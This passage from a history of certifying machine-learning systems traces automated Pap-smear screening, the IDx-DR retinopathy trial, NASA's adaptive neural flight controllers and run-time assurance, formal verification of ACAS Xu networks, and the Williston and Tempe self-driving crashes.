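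Laurie Mango of Neuromedical argued that trials of devices meant to replace human screening should cover rare abnormalities and a wide variety of patients and laboratories. Americans had over 50 million smears a year, so even rare cases could affect tens of thousands of women. PAPNET did not replace human screening, but less than five months after Mango made this argument, her company's main rival asked the FDA for permission to replace it.

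### From second reader to first

The rival was NeoPath, whose AutoPap system also scored Pap smears by computer. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, the agency had approved AutoPap in September 1995, about six weeks before PAPNET. Both approvals covered only rescreening. NeoPath now wanted AutoPap to screen slides first and select the ones people could skip.

The FDA's advisers rejected this new role in September 1996. NeoPath returned with data from about 31,500 slides, as Citeline's *In Brief* reported, and the FDA approved the role in May 1998. According to Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the FDA record, AutoPap could mark up to 25 per cent of slides as needing "no further review". People still read all the others, and at least 15 per cent of slides went to a second human reader. Laboratories were not to use AutoPap on slides they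 had designated as high-risk.

This was a large step because a mistake by AutoPap could give a woman with cancer a negative result that no person had checked, whereas a mistake by PAPNET left a patient with the result she would have had anyway. The FDA limited the danger by restricting which slides the machine could clear.

PAPNET's price was hard to justify. In *PAPNET-Assisted Re-screening of Cervical Smears*, O'Leary tested it on 5,478 negative smears at a US military institute and found a handful of abnormalities, none premalignant, at $40 per smear. Neuromedical, once worth $400 million, filed for bankruptcy in March 1999, according to In Vivo's *Demise of a Wall Street Star*. Weeks later, results from a large British trial showed that PAPNET was at least as accurate as conventional screening. Kmietowicz (1999), in *Computer system boosts accuracy of cervical testing*, reported that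 Britain might have it in place by the end of the year. According to FDA records, PAPNET's American approval was withdrawn in 2009, by which time another company owned the system.

Regulators gave radiology software authority more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, dates the first approved detection aid for mammograms to June 1998. Approvals followed for software that helped with diagnosis in July 2017 and for software that helped staff decide which patients to see first (triage) in February 2018.

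### A diagnosis without a doctor reading the images

On 11 April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy. This is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR was meant for ordinary clinics with no eye specialist.

Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye, and one algorithm checks their quality. Several detectors, most of them neural networks, then look for particular kinds of damage, such as bleeding, and another learned algorithm combines their outputs. The system reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. This resembles the modular design that Kurd and Kelly had hoped would make networks easier to analyse, since a specialist can at least understand what each detector is for.

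*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of IDx-DR that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care clinics. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside company held the frozen software so that IDx could not alter it. Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes before took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded those images by majority vote.

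The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. IDx and the FDA had discussed targets for both before the trial.

| | Value the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
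| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

These results come from a statistical model. By simple count, IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease (87.4 per cent) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5 per cent). Both results beat their targets. But the confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8 per cent, so the trial ruled out a sensitivity as low as 75 per cent but did not show that it was above 85 per cent. Another 40 participants had no expert grading. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

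The test misses one patient in eight, but Abràmoff and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found only 33 to 73 per cent of cases by the same standard. Without the test, many of the intended patients would have had no examination.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, explains why the agency could accept missed cases. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch what an earlier one missed. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The FDA also required IDx to describe its algorithms and submit a hazard analysis and conventional traceability documents, but the evidence that the system could recognise the disease came from the trial.

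The FDA authorised the system only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, using pictures from one model of camera. IDx had to train users and define which later changes would need a new FDA review. The FDA's definition of the new category, retinal diagnostic software, includes the term "adaptive algorithm", although the version in the trial was frozen.

Abràmoff and colleagues call IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. It gave both positive and negative results without human review. AutoPap had already been clearing slides without human review for 20 years, but people still made every positive finding.

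### What a trial can miss

How well trial evidence predicts later performance depends on how closely the trial matches later use. In a laboratory study, an almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97 per cent, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less experienced photographers and a stricter reference standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic eye disease, reports that when researchers in the Netherlands tested IDx-DR, its sensitivity varied with the standard used, from 91 per cent under one grading scheme to 68 per cent under another.

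The results are also optimistic because the main analysis left out 33 people whose pictures were not good enough for the system to read, ten of whom had the disease. The label tells clinics to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist, which is a reasonable safeguard if clinics follow it. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a 2026 study, found that sensitivity and specificity both fell when patients without usable pictures were included.

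Rare cases are harder to test. All 16 people in the trial with the most advanced form of retinopathy got a positive result, but a system that missed one such patient in six would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching 16 in a row. A form of the disease that affects one patient in a thousand would probably not appear among 198 patients. The trial was also not designed to measure how well the system detects other eye diseases. IDx-DR did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

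Users may also change their behaviour once they trust a device. At the 1996 workshop, Paul Krieger of Corning Clinical Laboratories warned that people reading smears might become complacent and detect less. But in Sydney, Farnsworth and colleagues had the impression that staff became more cautious because they knew PAPNET would check their negative slides, though they did not measure this. No doctor reads the same images as IDx-DR, so none can become careless, but a patient with a negative result might skip the eye examination that would have found glaucoma.

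Laboratories also departed from the conditions of approval. Titus (2006) found in *How Pap test automation is playing out* that some American laboratories ran high-risk slides on AutoPap's successor, although its original approval excluded such slides. Some users thought the exclusion made no sense because it denied the most sensitive method to the patients who needed it most. In Europe, many laboratories let the machine clear as many as half of their slides, twice the American limit. The laboratories may have had good reasons, but the American trial data did not cover these uses.

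### Where failures must be rarer

The FDA accepted error rates that would be too high for most industrial safety functions. If each patient with retinopathy counts as a demand on the system, IDx-DR failed on about 13 per cent of demands. SIL 1, the least strict industrial level, allows at most 10 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a dangerous failure in a factory may injure someone at once, while a patient whose retinopathy is missed can usually be screened again. If errors were independent, the chance of missing the same patient twice would be under 2 per cent, but it is probably higher, because an eye that is hard to read one year may be hard to read the next.

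A larger trial could support a stricter limit on the miss rate, but the number of participants needed eventually becomes impractical. By the same reasoning as for failure-free test hours, showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 patients with the disease and no misses. About a quarter of the participants in the IDx-DR trial had the disease, so the trial would need roughly 12,000 people. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would require more than a million.

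A trial also cannot show that a system makes only one error in 100,000 if the experts who mark its answers make many more. In the IDx-DR trial, a separate kind of scan revealed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, but the expert readers had identified only six of them from the photographs.

With 50 million smears screened a year, a regulator that followed up patients could measure failure rates too low for any trial to detect, and Krieger suggested that the FDA require monitoring after approval. But failures would harm patients while the regulator collected the data. That may be acceptable when a device improves on a fallible human reader and the disease leaves time for another test. It is much harder to accept for an aircraft's flight controls, where one failure can kill everyone on board.

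## Neural networks in experimental flight control, 1999 to 2017

In 1999, NASA began flying a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network helped set the flight controls. Later versions kept learning during flight to help pilots control damaged aircraft. They showed some promise, but nobody found a way to certify them for airliners. Engineers made more progress by having a certified system take over when a network produced faulty outputs, and by proving properties of small networks whose training had ended.

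### An earlier project without a network

In 1989, the crew of a DC-10 lost the use of all its control surfaces and steered with the engines until it crashed at Sioux City. NASA responded with a computer system that flew an MD-11 by engine thrust alone, and the airliner landed that way in August 1995. According to Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), a deep neural network translated the pilot's commands into thrust and kept learning during flight.

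The MD-11's thrust-only flight control system used ordinary feedback, so it is not an early case of a learned component in an airliner. In *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System*, Burcham, Maine and colleagues (1996) describe how the computer compared the flight path the pilot had selected with the actual one, multiplied the difference by set factors, and adjusted the engines. Test engineers could change those factors, but no learning algorithm did. NASA's own account likewise mentions only standard autopilot controls and new programming in the flight computers.

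### What the F-15 networks adjusted

Engineers trained the first F-15 network on wind-tunnel data, and it did not continue learning in flight. Its job was to supply numbers that describe how the aircraft responds to its controls. *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* (Davidson, Bosworth and colleagues, 2003) reports that the network's output at first went only to recording instruments. The network then supplied its numbers to a working controller, and the pilot could switch quickly back to the conventional one. FlightGlobal reported 15 flights in four weeks, at up to 1.2 times the speed of sound. NASA was pleased, though some pilots found the handling "a bit sloppy".

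Flights with a more ambitious design began in 2006. Its controller contained a reference model, a formula for how the F-15 should respond to the stick. The controller calculated which movements of the control surfaces should produce that response, measured the aircraft's actual response, and corrected the difference. Three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections when the ordinary ones were not enough.

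Each network was little more than a weighted sum:

U = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

The inputs b included the pilot's commands and the measured errors, and U was the extra command. The pitch network had seven weights. If the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces, jams, pulling the stick back raises the nose with only half the expected force and also rolls the aircraft. A suitable weight can cancel the roll by adding an opposite roll command whenever the pilot pulls back.

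The networks learned by changing each weight 80 times a second, at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = −G(Z bᵢ + L|Z|wᵢ)

Here Z is a signal calculated from the error, and G sets how fast the network learns. The first term moves the weight in the direction that should reduce the error, and the second pulls it back towards zero so that it does not grow without limit. The networks ignored errors that fell within a small range, called a "dead zone", so that they would not keep adjusting to a healthy aircraft. The engineers set the dead zones at 120 per cent of the errors they saw in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres without a failure.

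### Mixed results in the air

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes tests of the networks in which two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft during a simulated failure that held the left stabilator still. The pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Both rated precise tracking 2 without the failure and mostly 3 or 4 with it, and the networks brought no consistent improvement. In two of three tests with the networks on, one pilot rated sideways control 7 because the aircraft rocked from side to side as he tried to correct it.

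Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking mainly to one weight, which fed the roll motion into the pitch command. A larger value of another weight would have offset this effect, but that weight barely changed during the task because the roll errors fell inside its dead zone. The dead zone kept the weight from adjusting to small errors, as a precaution against learning too much.

The pilots adapted too. With no network engaged either time, one pilot gave precise tracking with the jammed stabilator a rating of 5 on his first attempt and 3 on a later date.

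The networks did better with a different failure. Engineers could destabilise the aircraft by changing how its canards, small extra wings near the nose, responded to the angle of the airflow. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured the phase margin, roughly how much extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it starts to oscillate. More negative canard settings mean a worse failure.

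| Canard setting | Phase margin without networks | Phase margin with networks |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 17° | 46° |

However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, especially after large failures, and this made the controls still more responsive. Bosworth warned that this could eventually set off vibrations in the aircraft's structure. The margins in the table therefore describe the networks at only one stage of their learning.

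A revised design removed some troublesome inputs, simplified the dead zones and slowed learning during violent manoeuvres. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that precise tracking with a jammed stabilator received an average rating of 4 without networks, 5 with the earlier networks and 3 with the revised ones (lower is better). There were too few ratings to be definitive, but the largest roll error in a comparable manoeuvre also fell by half, from about 14 degrees per second to 7.

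### Limiting and disengaging the network

The networks ran on a single processor with no duplicate, while the conventional flight controls had four channels. The engineers most feared a "hardover", a faulty command that drives a control surface rapidly to an extreme and keeps it there.

Their first monitor switched to the conventional controls if the aircraft went outside set limits on speed, altitude, acceleration and other quantities. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, found in simulation that the monitor reacted too slowly. After a pitch hardover, it disengaged the network at 6 g (six times normal gravity), but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

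They added a "floating limiter", which watched the network's command instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It worked like this:

1. The limiter placed a window around the current command. Inside the window, the network could change its command as fast as it liked.
2. The window followed the command, but only slowly. A command that kept pushing in one direction soon reached the edge, where the limiter held it back and told the network to stop learning.
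3. If the command stayed at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controls took over.

In the same simulated hardover, the aircraft now reached only about 2.3 g. The engineers also inserted hardovers at half-second intervals throughout simulated manoeuvres, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They did not fly a test if the simulated loads exceeded 80 per cent of the airframe's design limit, unless further analysis showed that the scripted stick movements had partly caused those loads. The limiter sometimes disengaged a network that was working properly, which did little harm on a research flight but would be serious for a pilot who needed the network to stay in the air.

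### Why this did not lead to an airliner

NASA had a good deal of evidence. Larson and colleagues tested the software against written requirements, compared simulations with flights and had pilots try it in a simulator. The design also had a stability proof based on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves somewhat like stored energy. If this quantity must shrink whenever the errors or the network's weights become large, the errors and weights cannot grow without limit.

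That proof guarantees a bound, but the bound may be larger than an aircraft or its pilot can tolerate. Burken and colleagues cite the proof for the same family of controllers that produced the rocking. They also found that a delay of four or five computing cycles, about a twentieth of a second, between the networks and the flight computer made the problem worse.

Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many flights under randomly varied conditions, can cover a great many cases but not all of them. Ladkin quotes NASA researchers who in 2010 described the usual method as covering an "exhaustive state space" this way. An adaptive network's weights are part of that state, and they depend on everything the aircraft has done since learning began. Simulators of damaged aircraft are far from perfect, and testing on even a perfect one would take the 3 billion failure-free hours required where a failure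 would be catastrophic.

Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, blamed the certification process for the absence of learning controllers from commercial aircraft. Pullum, Taylor and Darrah had already published *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (2007), which arose from NASA's needs and drew on over five years of research. It supplemented IEEE 1012, a general standard for checking software, so it could help developers organise the work but did not give airliner manufacturers an accepted route to approval.

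Studies for the regulators followed. *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a 2013 draft in FAA format by Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, carried a notice that it was not certification policy. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, written for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) identified the underlying conflict between adaptive systems and civil certification, which assumes that developers completely specify and verify correct behaviour before a system operates.

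The F-15 shows where learning in flight conflicts with DO-178C. The learning rule is a few lines of ordinary code, so a developer could trace it to a requirement and test every line. But the rule only determines how the weights change, and the weights that will control the aircraft do not exist until it is in flight. A requirement for those weights would have to define correct behaviour after damage that nobody has foreseen. A developer could therefore satisfy much of the standard and still not know whether the aircraft would be safe.

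Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, thought standards such as DO-178B worked best in conservative fields, where committees could build on long experience. He preferred safety cases for faster-moving fields, but a developer would still need evidence about the network's weights.

### Run-time assurance

The F-15's limiter is an example of run-time assurance, a method that makes safety depend on something other than the network. Run-time assurance develops the idea of the safety bag from the industrial standards of the 1990s. Rushby's slides, *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, use the computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture as the model.

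Suppose a delivery drone has a learned controller and must stay out of an airport's airspace. Engineers first build a simple backup controller that turns the drone round, and certify it by conventional means. They then work out the recoverable region, which contains every combination of position and speed from which the backup can still turn in time. In flight, the system repeats these steps many times a second:

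1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A certified monitor measures the drone's position and speed and calculates the worst place it could reach before the next check.
3. If that place is inside the recoverable region, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise it gives control to the backup.
4. The backup turns the drone round. The learned controller may get control back once the drone is well inside the region, which prevents rapid switching to and fro.

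A drone that starts in the recoverable region cannot leave it, because the switch acts before any command could take the drone out. This holds whatever the network does, so nobody has to verify the network for this purpose. The certifier has to check the sensors, monitor, switch and backup, and the calculation of the region. The F-15's first monitor failed because that calculation did not allow for momentum, so the monitor acted only when the aircraft reached a limit.

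In 2017 the standards body ASTM International adopted the method in F3269, a standard practice for limiting the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. A 2021 revision put "run-time assurance" in the title and dropped the restriction to unmanned aircraft. The standard gave developers a recognised way to use software they could not fully verify, provided they had a verifiable backup.

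A damaged aircraft may have no safe backup for the neural network. The conventional controller was designed for an undamaged aircraft, so switching to it could cause the crash that the network was preventing. NASA's tests avoided this problem because they only simulated the damage, and the aircraft's control surfaces still worked.

Rushby considered removing the monitor's limits after the aircraft was damaged, but a false detection of damage would give an unverified network full control of a healthy aircraft. He thought an automatic switch for removing the limits would be impossible to certify, and he expected that pilots would never use a manual one. Run-time assurance therefore made learned controllers easier to accept as a convenience, but not as a last resort.

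### Proving what a small network will do

Engineers can avoid some of these problems if the network is frozen and small enough to analyse mathematically. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated a table that scores five pieces of advice for each encounter with another aircraft: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

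The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to reproduce its scores. A later version took up less than 3 megabytes. It used 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft would be at the same height. Each network had 300 units in six layers and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both.

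Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) then checked these networks with a method called Reluplex. To prove a property, the program searches for an input that violates it. The units use the ReLU function, so each either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once the program fixes which of the two each unit does, the network becomes linear equations and inequalities that standard techniques can solve. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The number of combinations also makes structural coverage impractical for such networks.

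Reluplex avoids trying most of the combinations. It starts with a solution in which some units break the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only if a unit keeps breaking the rule after repairs. If no case contains a violation of the property, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including those that nobody would have thought to test.

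| Property, in simplified form | Networks checked | Result | Total run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
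| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| If it is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| If the height difference is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |

The violations are as useful as the proofs, because each comes with an input that a developer can examine. However, Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle affect a result. Katz and colleagues also checked only ten properties, and a network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in some other encounter.

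ACAS Xu suited this method unusually well. Its inputs are a few physical quantities with known ranges, so an engineer can express "near and approaching from the left" as numerical limits, and the original table shows what the network should do. A camera image has thousands or millions of inputs, and nobody can write limits on pixel values that cover every picture of a pedestrian and nothing else. For vision networks, researchers usually prove only that changing the pixels of one particular picture by less than a set amount will not alter the answer. Such a proof gives a certifier little evidence about how the network will handle other pictures.

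Verification tools have become much faster. In recent competitions, the best settled each ACAS Xu problem within about two minutes. By 2025, the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, could handle some image networks with millions of weights, but its proofs about images were still mostly narrow. European aviation regulators later included formal proof among the methods a developer could use for a trained network.

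In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues proposed using the networks where their advice was proven acceptable and keeping the relevant parts of the original table as a backup everywhere else.

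## Learned perception reaches the road before the standards, 2011 to 2020

A car that steers itself has to recognise vehicles, people and lane markings in camera images, and by the mid-2010s neural networks did this better than hand-written programs. Carmakers wanted these networks, although nobody could verify them mathematically. The networks reached public roads even though the industry's main safety standard did not mention machine learning. Fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018 exposed gaps in that standard and in the law, and by 2020 standards bodies had produced two partial solutions.

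### No approval needed

Driverless vehicles improved quickly in the 2000s. Ladkin recounts that none finished the 2004 desert race held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Five finished the 212-kilometre course in 2005, and six teams completed a course in simulated city traffic in 2007. Manufacturers then used this experience to build driver assistance, which they sold for use on ordinary roads.

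ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, came out in 2011. It was voluntary, and its second edition in 2018 still had no requirements for learned components. Those came later, in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

In 2019 the United States still had no federal standard for automatic emergency braking or automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle standards, but manufacturers certify their own cars' compliance. The agency can investigate defects and require recalls once cars are on the road. Its standards tend to come many years after a technology is introduced. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, appeared on new cars in the 1990s, but NHTSA made it compulsory for all light vehicles only from September 2011.

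In Europe, a national authority must give type approval before a manufacturer can sell a new model. Regulators could therefore intervene earlier, but their rules mostly covered what a car did. The international steering rules, for instance, long limited automatic steering to about 10 km/h, except for corrections that helped a driver stay in lane. The rules were the same whether a programmer had written the software or an algorithm had trained it, so an authority could approve a car containing a neural network without assessing the network.

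### What counts as a pedestrian

A company that wanted to apply ISO 26262 to a neural network would have found much of it unusable. The software part lists 75 development techniques, 34 of them for single units of software. Salay and colleagues checked each of the 34 against a learned unit and found that about 40 per cent did not apply. Others worked unchanged, such as fault injection, which testers can do by breaking a network's links or changing its weights at random. A walk-through, in which engineers go through the code together, would need adapting. The highly recommended techniques that carried over directly were mostly those for the lower integrity levels, where they matter least. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should state the purpose of each technique, such as making the software clearer to a reviewer, and let developers find another way to achieve it.

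In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) later estimated how much of the standard's checking depends on having a specification and how much on being able to understand the component. They gave each method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, then calculated the share of the total weight that belonged to methods that remained usable, averaged over the four integrity levels.

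| Component | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| People can interpret it, but it has no specification | 50% | 52% |
| It has a specification, but people cannot interpret it | 26% | 97% |

A network that detects pedestrians usually has neither a full specification nor a form that people can interpret, so even less would survive.

Better documentation may not solve the problem. Salay and colleagues argued for learned components on the grounds that nobody can fully specify "pedestrian", an idea they took from a 2012 paper on driver assistance by Spanfelner and others. A car has to recognise human categories, and psychological research suggests that rules capture these only in part. The standard could still require conventional programming for functions that engineers can specify completely.

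This is a good argument that rules are not enough, but it does not show that learning from examples is sufficient. Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better training data could bring the error rate low enough for the higher integrity levels. They proposed running several detectors with different designs and training sets and treating disagreement as a warning, or letting the network choose only among manoeuvres already known to be safe. However, detectors trained separately may still fail on the same difficult images. A car could also avoid part of the problem by braking for any solid object in its way without identifying it, but it would still have to predict where the object was going, which depends a good deal on what the object is.

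Salay and colleagues also advised against "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. A conventional design has separate parts for tasks such as finding the lane and planning a path, and an assessor can examine each one. In an end-to-end network, any such parts emerge during training and may change arbitrarily when the developer retrains the network. In some cases, the network also needs exponentially more training data. They wanted the standard to allow learning only inside individual components, with ordinary software connecting them.

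Their last concern was that a driver may stop watching the road because the assistance seems more capable than it is. Someone may then die even though nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 26262 did not cover this case, because it defined a hazard as a source of harm caused by *malfunctioning* behaviour.

### The truck at Williston

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S using Autopilot. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from traffic ahead, but the driver was supposed to watch the road throughout. Engineers call this division of work Level 2 on a scale of automation from 0 to 5. Tesla's camera supplier, Mobileye, used neural networks for some recognition tasks, but the official inquiry concerned the system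 as a whole.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules. Its *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that data from the car contained no sign that it had ever detected the truck. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on, but neither activated. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and registered the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time.

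NHTSA opened a defect investigation covering 43,781 Teslas and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. The car had worked as designed. Its emergency braking was meant to prevent rear-end collisions, and no manufacturer in the agency's survey had designed its braking for crossing traffic. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash, because it let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

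One of these warnings, in the owner's manual, was that the automatic steering was for highways that vehicles enter and leave by ramps, with no cross traffic. The highway at Williston had junctions and driveways, but the software did not restrict Autopilot by class of road. It treated this highway as a "preferred" one, on which the car could travel at up to 90 mph.

The conditions in which a system is designed to work are its **operational design domain**. The US Department of Transportation introduced the idea in its automated vehicle policy of September 2016, and said that the domain should cover at least the type of road, the area, the range of speeds and conditions such as weather. A developer who excludes crossing traffic from the domain does not have to show that the car can handle it. But the safety evidence is then worth little if the car will also drive where there is crossing traffic,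 as happened at Williston, where the limit existed only in the manual.

### 5.6 seconds at Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. The system was meant to drive without help on mapped routes (Level 4) but was still under development, so an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

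The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
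| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The car's sensors detected the woman in good time. But whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

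Developers must expect learned perception to misclassify objects. Uber had designed its software to discard an object's past positions when its label changed, so a series of wrong labels left the software unable to predict where the pedestrian was going. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

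Braking could still have helped in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had programmed it to wait one second whenever a situation called for hard braking. If the system's maximum braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gently rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. If the car had braked at the system's limit of 0.71 g as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at under 20 mph.

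The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

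That left the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34 per cent of her time on the move looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had made such inattention likely and had done little to detect it:

- Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.
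- A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.
- Uber trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, and they met them routinely, yet the software had no such expectation.
- The division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

The Uber operator had completed the same route 73 times. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the automation gets better. This is a serious problem for any safety argument that treats a human supervisor as the backup for a learned component. The operator had only seconds to react, unlike the clinician who checked a neural network's output in the 1990s and had time to look again.

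### What the crashes changed

Companies changed more than the law did. Four months after the Williston crash, Tesla updated Autopilot to warn inattentive drivers sooner in many situations, and to lock them out of automatic steering for up to an hour if they repeatedly ignored the warnings. The NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention, and most had replied with plans by late 2019. Tesla's improved warnings did not enable the car to detect a crossing truck. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer that was crossing a Florida highway, and its driver also died, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

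Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two people in each car, limited speed to 25 mph and kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It also had a new safety department. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, a change it could evidently have made earlier.

Pennsylvania published guidance for testers in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there obtained one. Arizona suspended Uber but did not change its rules, so any other company could still test as Uber had. Uber had not broken any federal vehicle standard, even by disabling the Volvo's braking. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16, while 62 developers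 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended making the assessments mandatory and having NHTSA evaluate them, but NHTSA showed no sign of planning its own standards for automated driving.

### Counting miles and counting lives

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a company would have to drive its cars to show from their record that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same formula that gives the failure-free hours for aircraft software, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent better than human drivers would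 take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

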